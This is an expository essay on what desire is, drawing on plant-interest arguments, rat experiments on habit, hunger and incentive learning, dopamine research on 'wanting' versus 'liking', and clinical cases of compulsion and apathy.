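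Recent work on climbing peas shows how much word choice can matter. *When two become one* describes an experiment in which researchers cut a support in two, so that the roots could detect only one part and the shoot only the other. The plants still climbed, but their tendrils moved more slowly when the two parts stood on opposite sides of the pot. The study calls this "perceptual completion", psychologists' term for seeing a partly hidden object as a whole. One could also say that the roots respond to one part and the tendrils to the other, and that the plant slows when the signals conflict. *Asymmetrical distribution of supports affect pea plants movement and shape* is more careful. It examines whether peas can tell different quantities of supports apart, but says that the physiological mechanism still needs study and that the finding may not extend beyond the one variety tested.

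Much of the argument about plant "cognition" and "intelligence" is probably about words, but that is harder to believe of the argument about feeling. Either a pea feels something when light reaches it or it does not, and on Strawson's and Smithies's theories this decides whether it can want light. The experiments here provide little evidence either way. Kacelnik avoids the question. He does not call plants intelligent in the sense used for humans or other animals, but he thinks biologists can model plants' decisions as they would an intelligent agent's. In Chalmers's terms, that would give peas at least quasi-desires.

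### Having an interest and taking an interest

Someone who thinks peas want nothing may still think that drought is bad for them. Vaccination is in a baby's interest even though the baby has no desire for it, and plants might have interests in the same way. Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* uses "having interests" in this minimal sense, in which something has interests if things can be good or bad for it, whether or not it has a mind. Interests and desires can also conflict, as when a smoker wants a cigarette. So a plant's need for nitrogen is not evidence that it wants nitrogen.

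Biocentrists, who think that all living things deserve moral consideration, say that trees and fungi have interests. They usually argue from function. Roots are for absorbing water, so watering a tree is good for it, whether or not anyone cares about the tree. One objection is that a kitchen knife has functional parts too, such as an edge for cutting and a curve that lets the blade rock back and forth. If functional organisation gives the tree interests, then the knife seems to have an interest in being kept sharp. Philosophers call this the problem of scope.

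Gary Varner answers that only natural selection creates the right kind of function. But it is unclear why a function's origin should matter, and on his view any organism that synthetic biologists design from scratch would have no interests. Paul Taylor says that a machine's goals are derived from ours, while a living thing's goals are its own. John Basl and Ronald Sandler reply that breaking a sheep's legs is bad for the sheep, even though people breed sheep for human purposes. Basl accepts that artefacts have interests, but he thinks that these interests, like those of plants, generally do not matter morally.

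Moosavi thinks Basl's version of the argument goes wrong by trying to derive what is good for a thing from the causes that explain its existence. In Mark Bedau's example, a stick floating down a river gets pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, but creating the backwash is not good for the stick. Moosavi makes the same objection to accounts that base functions on self-maintenance, and it seems to apply equally to the enactive idea that self-production is the source of value.

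Moosavi herself proposes that calling something a function already assumes that someone or something benefits. A heart's pumping benefits the animal, and a car's carrying capacity benefits people. The functions of a tree's roots do not depend on any benefit to people or other organisms, so the beneficiary must be the tree. On this account, knives and cars do not have interests, but Moosavi admits that it works only if functions involve value, which many philosophers of biology deny. It also provides no independent way to tell which things have interests, because it only spells out what people commit themselves to when they say that parts have functions.

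The claim that the plant itself is the beneficiary is also questionable. A pea plant is an annual, so it dies after setting seed. Moosavi counts reproduction among an organism's own ends, but a pea pod most obviously benefits the seeds inside it, which will grow into other plants.

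## Hungry rats and the difference between a need and a desire

A hungry rat needs food and seems to want it. Needing and wanting usually go together, so watching a rat eat does not show whether it desires the food or only needs it. From the early 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and his collaborators at Cambridge found ways to distinguish the two. They changed how much a rat valued a food and then checked whether the rat still worked for it.

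### Spoiling the reward

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press out of habit. In that case, the food has strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the rat now presses when it sees the lever. Or the rat may press because it knows that pressing brings food and it currently values that food. Psychologists call this goal-directed action. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a goal-directed action involves a representation of the goal in memory, while a habit is more automatic. A hungry rat will press in either case, as long as the food is good.

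Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they let the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group ate the pellets and was made ill at separate times. The researchers then gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, call this the first report of the effect.

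Leaving food out of the final test was important. If pellets had kept coming, even a rat acting from habit could have stopped pressing, because each press would have led to something nasty. Without food in the test, no rat ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are nasty.

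The rats changed their behaviour before it had brought them any bad pellets, whereas *A. brasilense* responds only to a chemical's current effect on it. Belief and desire also seem to be separate in the rat, unlike in *E. coli*. The researchers changed how much the rats valued the pellets but did nothing to change what they knew about getting them.

### When pressing becomes a habit

A year later, Adams reported that rats with much more training kept pressing after the food had lost its value. People do something similar when they type an old password the day after changing it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of replications. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which extensive training did not produce habits, and López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a contrary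 result from 2002.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that a habit forms when a rat stops experiencing a connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets, not through repetition itself. A rat that is still learning varies its speed, and gets more or less food accordingly. Once it presses at a steady rate, it no longer experiences this connection. The same idea predicts that habits will form more easily when pressing faster makes little difference to the amount of food. Suppose a rat gets one pellet for every 10 presses. Pressing 20 times a minute earns it 2 pellets, and pressing 40 times earns it 4. If instead a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press delivers it, the rat gets roughly one pellet a minute at either speed. Devaluation experiments have tended to support the prediction, since rats trained in the first way usually respond more to a loss in the food's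 value.

Dickinson's idea may also explain why an animal with two things to do is slower to form habits, since while it does one, it finds out what happens when it does not do the other. Klossek and colleagues tested this with people in 2011, using video clips as rewards. Some participants could choose between two actions throughout training, while others practised the same actions one at a time. The experimenters then showed each participant one of the clips until they were tired of it. Participants who had been free to choose now preferred the action that produced the other clip, but those who had practised one action at a time chose both equally.

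Habits can also form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, which gave the rats a clear signal to press. After one session, they still pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. By the sixth session, eating their fill no longer reduced their pressing.

Mice can pass the test too. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes mice that pressed a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before each test, they were given either that flavour or another to drink for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. They drank similar amounts on both days, so a difference in fullness does not explain the result.

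### Learning what a food is worth when hungry

If rats work for food because they value it, making them hungrier should make them work harder. Bernard Balleine tested this in 1992. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten. Then he made them hungry and tested them with the lever no longer delivering food. Their hunger had no detectable effect on how often they pressed. Other rats were allowed to eat the new food while hungry before the test, and they did press more.

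The same thing happens in reverse: rats that learn to press a lever while hungry go on pressing as much when they are full, unless they have already eaten that food while full. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995). As soon as Balleine's rats became hungry, they pushed more at the panel in front of the food tray, although they did not press the lever more to put food there. So the rats in these experiments were not just slow to notice their own condition.

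Dickinson and Dawson had already found something similar when they changed rats from hungry to thirsty. While the rats were hungry, some learned to press for dry pellets and others for a sugar solution. A sugar solution is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, but when thirsty, the rats trained with it pressed more than the others only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Without that experience, the two groups pressed about equally.

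Psychologists call this process incentive learning. When an animal's state changes, it has to consume something to learn how much that thing is worth to it in the new state. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* gives the example of children who miss a meal, get grumpy rather than hungry, and are shocked when they finally take a bite.

A later experiment ruled out a general increase in activity as the only explanation. Researchers trained rats to perform two actions for two different rewards, then let them try one of the rewards while very thirsty. When they were very thirsty again, the rats favoured the action that had earned that reward, whereas a general increase in activity would have increased both actions.

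Illness can work in the same way. Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after they had earned sugar solution by pressing a lever. In a later test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. The illness had apparently created an aversion that the rats had to experience before it affected their pressing, much as someone might discover only at the next mouthful that food poisoning has put her off prawns.

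There are exceptions. Rats that learn to press while thirsty and are then made hungry immediately favour an action that earned sugar solution over one that earned salt water. The researchers attributed this to an asymmetry between hunger and thirst. (Thirsty rats eat less dry food, so these rats may already have been somewhat hungry during training.)

Robert Rescorla's results from the early 1990s were a more serious problem. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after one of the rewards. The rats then did less of the action that had earned that reward, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the apparatus explains the difference. In their experiments the rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel, while Rescorla's rats could reach the reward without pushing anything. When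 the researchers removed the panel, hunger began to affect lever pressing directly.

To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order, which was reversed for half the rats. They then rewarded the sequence with sugar solution in a single session. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride immediately after the session, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the action that had come just before the reward than the other rats did, but as much of the earlier action. In a second experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Those rats did less of the earlier action than the rats that had not tasted it again, but tasting it made no further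 difference to the later action.

The groups were small, but an experiment that used fullness instead of illness had already produced the same pattern. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to food depend on a Pavlovian process, which responds directly to hunger or illness, while actions further from food depend on the value the animal has learned through experience.

### Is hunger a desire?

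Hunger is part of homeostasis, the way an animal keeps its body in balance. Much of homeostasis works by feedback. An animal that gets too hot sweats, and one that gets too cold shivers. But Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, points out that animals also act in advance, for instance by curling up in cold air before their temperature drops. The body can correct its temperature automatically, but to restore its stored energy the animal has to eat. Hormones such as ghrelin therefore act on the brain and make the animal hungry.

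Hunger also often comes before the body needs food. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes and when they smell something delicious. They even get hungrier if they wrongly believe they ate less than usual at their last meal. So someone can be hungry when her energy stores are full, and hunger is not simply a measure of need.

As Matthen describes it, Schroeder views hunger as a fleeting desire derived from a standing one. The standing desire belongs to the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and is to keep stored energy at its set level. This desire produces a desire to eat when eating would help. On Schroeder's theory, however, satisfying a derived desire does not drive learning, so the reward would have to be the return to balance rather than the meal.

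Matthen thinks this gets the timing wrong. Suppose someone is hungry in a strange city, wanders down a side street and finds something delicious. She will be more likely to try that street the next time she is hungry there, and she seems to learn this from the food itself rather than from the later rise in her blood sugar. Schroeder could reply that the brain treats the taste of food as early evidence that energy is on its way. But then the brain is responding to eating, which makes it less clear what the standing desire adds.

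Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, goes further and denies that hunger is a desire of any kind. He argues that the incentive-learning experiments show that desires and basic drives influence action in different ways. Balleine's rats had learned that pressing the lever brought food, so if hunger were a desire for food, it should have made them press more. It did so only after they had eaten the food while hungry. On Butlin's account, hunger changes how rewarding food is, and the animal's experience of that reward then changes what it desires.

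Matthen defends the ordinary view that to be hungry is to want to eat. He calls hunger an *underived* desire, because people don't reason their way to it from another desire, and a *pure* one, because it does not depend on any accompanying sensation. Stomach pangs often come with urgent hunger, but people get hungry at mealtimes without them. Hunger gives a person a reason to eat, which she can weigh against other reasons. Someone due at an oral examination may put off lunch without much effort, which suggests that hunger is not a reflex or a compulsion. Similarly, a hungry dog eats without knowing that food will restore its energy, but it can learn to wait for a command. *Desire and What it's Rational to Do* (Shaw 2020) gives a related account, in which basic desires have the biological function of making us responsive to reasons.

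Matthen says that he disagrees with Schroeder and Butlin because they use "derived" desire differently. He means a desire that a person reaches by reasoning, whereas they mean one that results from applying a more general disposition to particular conditions. This is a fair reply to Schroeder, but it does not address Butlin's evidence. A dog eating from its bowl is like a rat pushing the panel, and everyone agrees that hunger affects such actions directly. Butlin's case depends on the lever, which the rat has to press before there is any food to approach.

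Matthen could say that the rat wants to eat but does not yet realise that this food would satisfy its hunger. However, he denies that hunger is a desire for relief. He imagines an animal that is always hungry and eats constantly without becoming less hungry, and says hunger would still motivate it to eat. If hunger is just a desire to eat, a rat that knows how to get something to eat already knows enough to act on that desire. Matthen also cannot rely on how hunger feels to people. An adult has eaten most familiar foods both hungry and full, so her hunger and her desire for food will almost always rise and fall together, whether or not they are the same state.

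Butlin's distinction also has a weak point. In the experiments with two actions, some rats pulled the chain earlier in the sequence than others, and this determined whether pulling it depended on learned value or on the more direct process. If the direct effects of hunger also count as effects of a desire, then hunger is sometimes a desire. Butlin needs a reason not to count them, and calling them Pavlovian is a reason only if Pavlovian processes cannot involve desires.

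Some evidence suggests a similar division in people. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* (van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar, 2021) found that hunger changed actions driven by reinforcement but did not affect planning. This fits Butlin's view, although planning how to reach a goal is not the same as valuing it.

The learning theories of desire describe Balleine's rats differently. Pober identifies desire with expected reward, so hunger raises the reward a rat gets from eating, but its desire increases only after it has eaten and its expectations have changed. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the way the brain treats a reward on receipt, so the rat presumably wants the food more as soon as it is hungry, even though this doesn't affect its lever pressing. Pober's description fits the behaviour better. It also keeps most of what Butlin wanted, because it allows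 a need to change without immediately changing desire.

### Why animals would evolve preferences

*E. coli* finds food without anything that clearly counts as a desire for it, so why do rats need more? In *Affording Affordances*, Spurrett (2018) argues that preferences solve a problem facing any animal that has to choose between actions. A thirsty animal that sees a predator can keep drinking or flee. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty may find food on one side and water on the other, but it can't eat and drink at once. Whatever it does takes time and energy it could have spent on something else, and animals that choose well tend to do better.

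Some animals manage with fixed rules. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but they do not eat their own eggs while laying them. During laying, the slug releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it does not have to represent eating its young as bad. The rule is effective but wasteful, since a slug that lays its eggs next to other food misses a meal.

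Rats can make much finer choices. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover offered them one lever that delivered rewarding electrical stimulation to the brain and another that delivered sugar solution, and varied the amounts. Sometimes one lever delivered both. The rats took account of all the rewards and switched levers accordingly. For example, if a long burst of stimulation is worth 6 to a rat and some sugar solution is worth 4, the rat should choose the stimulation. But if the sugar lever also delivers a short burst worth 3, its total is 7 and the rat should switch.

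Shizgal and Conover concluded that rats must represent the value of such different things on a single scale. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that using a common scale is one good way to choose, and cites evidence that some brains have such a scale. In monkeys, activity in the brain areas that direct the eyes depends on how much reward the animal expects for looking in each direction, and some of the cells respond to social rewards as well as to drinks. None of this requires the animal to understand its preferences or even be aware of them.

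Matthen makes a similar argument about hunger. Corals and barnacles take what reaches them, but an animal that travels to find food has to choose between eating, sleeping and hiding. Plants are mostly in the same position as corals. A pea has limited material for roots, but it can grow them in both pots at once, whereas a rat cannot run in two directions at once. *E. coli* can move, but it can only run or tumble, so it has little to choose between.

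This leaves the question of why evolution would give animals hunger rather than just information about their bodies and a general desire to stay healthy. Matthen answers that no single fact about the body makes it a good time to eat. An animal does best if it also considers the time of day and whether rich food is available, and hunger combines all this into one motive.

Spurrett thinks animals that learn from the results of their actions must have preferences, because they have to register whether a result was better or worse than some standard. He is less sure whether an animal that learned nothing during its life could have them. Evolution could perhaps supply the values directly, but on Schroeder's theory they would be desires only if they also drove learning.

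Learning helps an animal with a varied diet. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the common assumption that evolution makes some outcomes, such as food, rewarding from birth, and adds that animals learn how desirable an outcome is in different states. Rats eat many things that their ancestors never encountered, so the value of a sucrose pellet to a thirsty rat could hardly be innate.

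## Dopamine, and wanting without liking in rats and patients

Dopamine is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into much of the rest of the brain. People often call it the pleasure chemical, and many scientists once thought of it that way. Morillo's theory of desire depends on that idea, whereas Schroeder's depends on dopamine driving learning. Both theories have to account for animals and patients with missing, damaged or overactive dopamine systems. Some of them seem to enjoy things they do not pursue, and others may pursue things they do not enjoy.

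### Better or worse than expected

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys while giving the monkeys drops of juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that a light came on shortly before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, they stopped firing when the juice was due.

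Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that the neurons were signalling a prediction error. Besides the received and expected reward, their version counts any change in what the animal can expect next:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here δ is the prediction error and r is the reward the animal has just received. V(s) is the value of the situation it was in a moment ago, meaning the reward it expected from then on. V(s′) is the value of its current situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

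Suppose the juice is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The monkey cannot predict when the light will come on, so for simplicity we set the value to 0 before the light, and also after the juice.

| What happens | r + γV(s′) − V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives after the light, before the monkey has learned | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | +10 |
| The light comes on, after learning | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 | +9 |
| Juice arrives as expected | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 | 0 |
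| The juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |

Each error also corrects the value that the monkey gives to the light. If the correction is half the error, the first drop of juice raises the light's value from 0 to 5. The second drop produces an error of only 5 and raises the value to 7.5, and later drops bring it closer to 10. This value is a single number that sums up how much reward has followed the light. It contains no information about juice, and would be the same if the light had led to an equally good piece of banana.

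### Mice that starve beside their food

Schultz's recordings show when dopamine neurons fire, but not what an animal needs them for. Richard Palmiter and his colleagues bred mice that cannot make dopamine. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, the mice are normal at birth but gradually eat and move less, and die at about three weeks old. L-DOPA, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, keeps them alive. They eat normally even when it restores dopamine in the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions, to only 10% of the usual level.

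These mice do not seem indifferent to food. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, recorded their licking and found that they still preferred sugar solution. But a preference involves choice, so it is not a pure measure of pleasure. Kent Berridge and his collaborators use facial reactions instead. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something nasty. The experimenter runs the solution straight into the rat's mouth, so the rat does not have to approach it or decide to drink. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that this makes the reactions a better guide to pleasure than the amount an animal eats, which also depends on its motivation.

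Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used this test on rats after a toxin had destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. Such rats starve unless someone feeds them, but their faces still showed the usual pleasure at sweetness. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor learning. They think it gives rewards and their cues *incentive salience*, the quality that makes an animal notice, approach and work for them. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not involve a considered goal.

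Too much dopamine has the opposite effect on motivation and also seems to leave pleasure unchanged. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 70% more dopamine than usual at their synapses. They ate and drank more and pursued a sweet reward more keenly, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted sugar. Other chemicals do increase these signs of pleasure. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* maps a small brain area where opioids and orexin, another chemical messenger, have this effect.

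Researchers who count licks are less sure that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure. A rat drinks in bursts, which are shorter when the sugar solution is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor also shorten the bursts, as if the rat liked the sugar less. One reply is that licking is voluntary, so shorter bursts could reflect weaker motivation. That may be right, but the case for separate systems for wanting and liking then depends heavily on the facial test.

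Researchers also disagree about what kind of motivation dopamine provides. *Putting desire on a budget* argues that it controls how much energy an animal is willing to spend. Changing a rat's dopamine does not change which food it prefers when food is freely available, but more dopamine makes it more willing to work for the better food. *Implication of dorsostriatal D3 receptors in motivational processes* reports a similar result. Rats with one type of dopamine receptor blocked in part of the striatum started working for sugar as usual but did not keep it up, though they still drank it and preferred it when it was free. If dopamine controls effort, a starving mouse may want the food in front of it but be unable to make even the small effort of eating, whereas on Berridge's view the food no longer attracts it.

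### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

Balleine's rats pressed a lever more when they became hungry only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. Salt gives a very different result. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a box. (This is Mike Robinson; Berridge's co-author in 1998 was Terry Robinson.) One lever appeared with a sound just before a salt solution ran into the rat's mouth through a tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats find it disgusting. A second lever, with a different sound, came before sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The solutions arrived whether or not the rats pressed the levers.

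The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its solution, the researchers injected the rats one night with two drugs that imitate a severe sodium shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it.

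The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and one rat went to its location before it came out. The rats were no more attracted to the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more active.

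The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards. Their faces now showed pleasure, but they were no more attracted to the lever than before. Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the researchers presented the levers alone again, and the salt lever had lost most of its appeal. The rats had not tasted the very strong solution since the day they enjoyed it, although they had been free to drink a weaker one in their cages.

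A stored value cannot explain this. Suppose the salt lever had a value of −5 by the end of training. That value could change only through a new prediction error, but the rats approached the lever on its first appearance, before anything new had followed it. Leaving out the salt on later trials would not explain much either, because getting 0 when −5 was expected gives an error of +5, which would raise the lever's value toward 0 but never above it. The return to normal is also hard to explain with a stored value, because the rats had liked the strong salt the last time it followed the lever.

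Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out any later rewards, it amounts to this:

"wanting" for a cue = learned value + log κ

The factor κ stands for the current state of the brain and body. If nothing has changed since training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue has the value the rat learned. If the learned value is −3 and κ rises to about 150, the natural logarithm is about 5 and the total becomes +2. Adding matters because multiplying −3 by a positive number could make the cue more or less repulsive, but not attractive.

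The equation describes the result only if κ rises for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, and nothing in the equation explains why it should. The rat must also remember that this lever signals saltiness, and its brain must treat saltiness as good when sodium is low. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rat needed a memory of the taste, but argue that it did not need a memory of the taste being good.

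The results probably differ from Balleine's because his rats had to press the lever to get food, whereas in the salt experiment the lever was only a signal, so a direct, Pavlovian process could make it attractive. Earlier experiments had found that rats newly short of sodium often fail to work for salt until they have tasted it in that state, though there are exceptions, especially when a lever is also a distinctive signal for salt.

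The experiment separates "wanting" from *remembered* liking. It is often used as an example of "wanting" without "liking", but it does not separate those two very well, because over 80% of the rats made pleasure faces at the salt lever before they had tasted any salt that day. The faces came mostly near the end of each presentation, after the rats had approached, so the pleasure may have followed the attraction. But a rat that was already enjoying the thought of salt would also go straight to the lever.

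The evidence about dopamine is also indirect. In another 21 rats, divided among four conditions, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that appears in recently active neurons. The combination of low sodium and the salt lever greatly increased Fos throughout the reward system, including the region that contains the dopamine neurons. This fits their account, but they did not test whether blocking dopamine would keep the lever from becoming attractive.

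### Adding the body to the prediction error

Later work has kept the prediction error but changed its inputs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons became less active than usual. When the rats were short of sodium, salt set off a larger response than sugar had. So the reward r for salt in Schultz's equation depends on the rat's need for sodium.

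*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* builds this into a learning model by making reward depend on how much closer the body gets to its set level. If a rat is 6 units short of sodium and a mouthful of salt supplies 4, the shortage falls to 2 and the reward is +4. If the rat already has the right amount, the same mouthful takes it 4 units too high and the reward is −4.

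That explains why salt tastes good to a rat that needs it and why its dopamine neurons respond. It does not by itself explain why the lever attracted the rats when they had received no salt. That requires the brain to recalculate the value of the lever as well. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which models the basal ganglia (the group of deep brain regions that includes the striatum), allows the animal's present state to alter the effect of what it learned earlier. A prediction-error model with this addition can account for the salt experiment, but it no longer treats present desire as just a record of past rewards, which was the claim Robinson and Berridge set out to refute.

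### Patients who cannot stop gambling

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and one way to treat it is with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who take them develop compulsions to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues studied 3,090 patients with the disease and published their main results in 2010. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains that the researchers chose patients at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them. A drug manufacturer supported the study. MDedge gives the rates that the team presented at an earlier conference:

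| Current problem | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

Interviews at one point in time miss people whose impulse control problems have ended or not yet begun. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, cites a French study in which 46% of patients on dopamine agonists developed such a problem within five years.

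Doctors do not prescribe agonists at random, so the difference in Weintraub's figures could partly reflect which patients get them. But *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found most of these behaviours more often in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped or had never taken them. That makes it more likely that the drugs are responsible.

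These patients are good evidence that stimulating dopamine receptors can strengthen motivation, but weaker evidence that it does so without increasing pleasure. The surveys counted behaviour and did not measure how much anyone enjoyed it, so a patient might gamble more because winning has become more exciting.

### Patients who do nothing until someone asks

The neurologist Dominique Laplane described people with almost the opposite problem. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. They had normal intelligence and little or no difficulty moving, but they did almost nothing on their own. When someone prompted them, they acted normally. A later review, *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001), adds that such patients typically say their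 minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* gives some examples. One morning, a 19-year-old woman's parents left her to rest briefly on a bench in a village square, and they found her still there after sunset. Another time she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she did not move as the shade of her umbrella shifted. A 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning would sit silently in front of his neurologist until asked a question, then answer it sensibly. He said he had been thinking of nothing. He was not sad or bored, and he had hardly changed after seven years.

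The experiment in *Disconnecting force from money* gives some support to the idea that these people have desires and lack only a trigger for acting on them. Thirteen such patients squeezed a hand grip, sometimes as hard as the experimenters asked and sometimes to win money, with a harder squeeze winning more. They followed the instructions as well as 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, and their skin responded to the sums of money in the same way. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake. The experimenters concluded that the damage had disconnected action from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

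A skin response shows that a patient registered the money, but not that the patient wanted it. The professor's description suggests that he had lost more than the impulse to start acting. He did things "without any liking or enthusiasm" and ate only on principle. A retired police officer with similar damage never asked for food, even after a day without eating, and ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as his favourites. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* therefore attributes the disorder to a fault in emotion, and notes that prompting does not always work.

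The missing-spark description is more convincing for some other patients. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with brain injuries who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but cannot get started. So someone may fail to act because they lack the desire or because they can't act on a desire they do have, and the two cases may look much the same from outside.

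### Which part is the desire?

Rats with almost no dopamine still enjoy sugar, which counts against Morillo's version of the pleasure theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some drugs cause pleasure without using the dopamine system. Neither finding refutes Strawson's version, because he, unlike Morillo, never identified pleasure with dopamine. But his version oddly implies that these rats want sugar even though they don't try to get it. He could compare them to his Weather Watchers, who have hopes but cannot act on them. Smithies can answer the sugar evidence more easily, because his theory concerns the pleasure of imagining something, and putting sugar on a rat's tongue doesn't show whether it enjoys the thought of sugar beforehand.

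*Pleasure and Desire* summarises a recent defence of the link between pleasure and desire. Carruthers thinks that desiring something means representing it with pleasure built in, and that this pleasure can be unconscious. When a person considers an option, the brain responds to the imagined result with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which affects the decision. He thinks desires also include an automatic urge to act, which does not enter directly into decisions. "Wanting" without "liking" could then be an urge that has grown out of proportion to the pleasure. But if the urge can grow by itself, it is not obvious that the pleasure is what makes the state a desire.

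For an action theorist, the starving mice and Laplane's patients have lost desires, however much they enjoy what they get. That seems right about the professor but wrong about patients who describe what they want to do and cannot start. An action theorist could say that these patients still have the disposition to act but something blocks it, as packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking. Millikan and Papineau can say that a state still has the function of producing action when damage prevents it from doing so. On either account, a doctor would need some other sign, such as what the patient feels or says, to tell which patients still have the desire.

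The learning theory faces conflicting results. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) discusses an experiment in which mice without dopamine received caffeine, which made them active enough to explore a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The next day, with their dopamine restored, they knew where to go, so they had learned without dopamine. But Siobhan Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, found that caffeine did not help such mice to prefer a lever that produced food over one that did nothing. Schroeder's theory concerns learning that depends on what an action leads to, so the lever tests it better. Even so, the mice may have learned which lever worked and lacked the motivation to show it.

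Pober's theory, based on expected reward, fitted Balleine's hungry rats better than Arpaly and Schroeder's, which is based on received reward. But the salt experiment suits Arpaly and Schroeder's theory. The rats that were short of sodium wanted salt before their experience of it had changed, and salt would already have counted as a reward if they had tasted it. Pober can reply that a rat may immediately work out a new expectation from its memory of the taste and its present need, but he then has to explain why Balleine's rats did not do the same.

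### Whether craving is a desire

Addictive drugs act on the dopamine system, so they may increase "wanting" directly. Berridge and Aldridge describe an addict's craving as a rise in *decision utility*, the weight something has in a person's choices. Decision utility can rise without any change in how much pleasure the person expects from the drug, remembers from last time, or gets from taking it.

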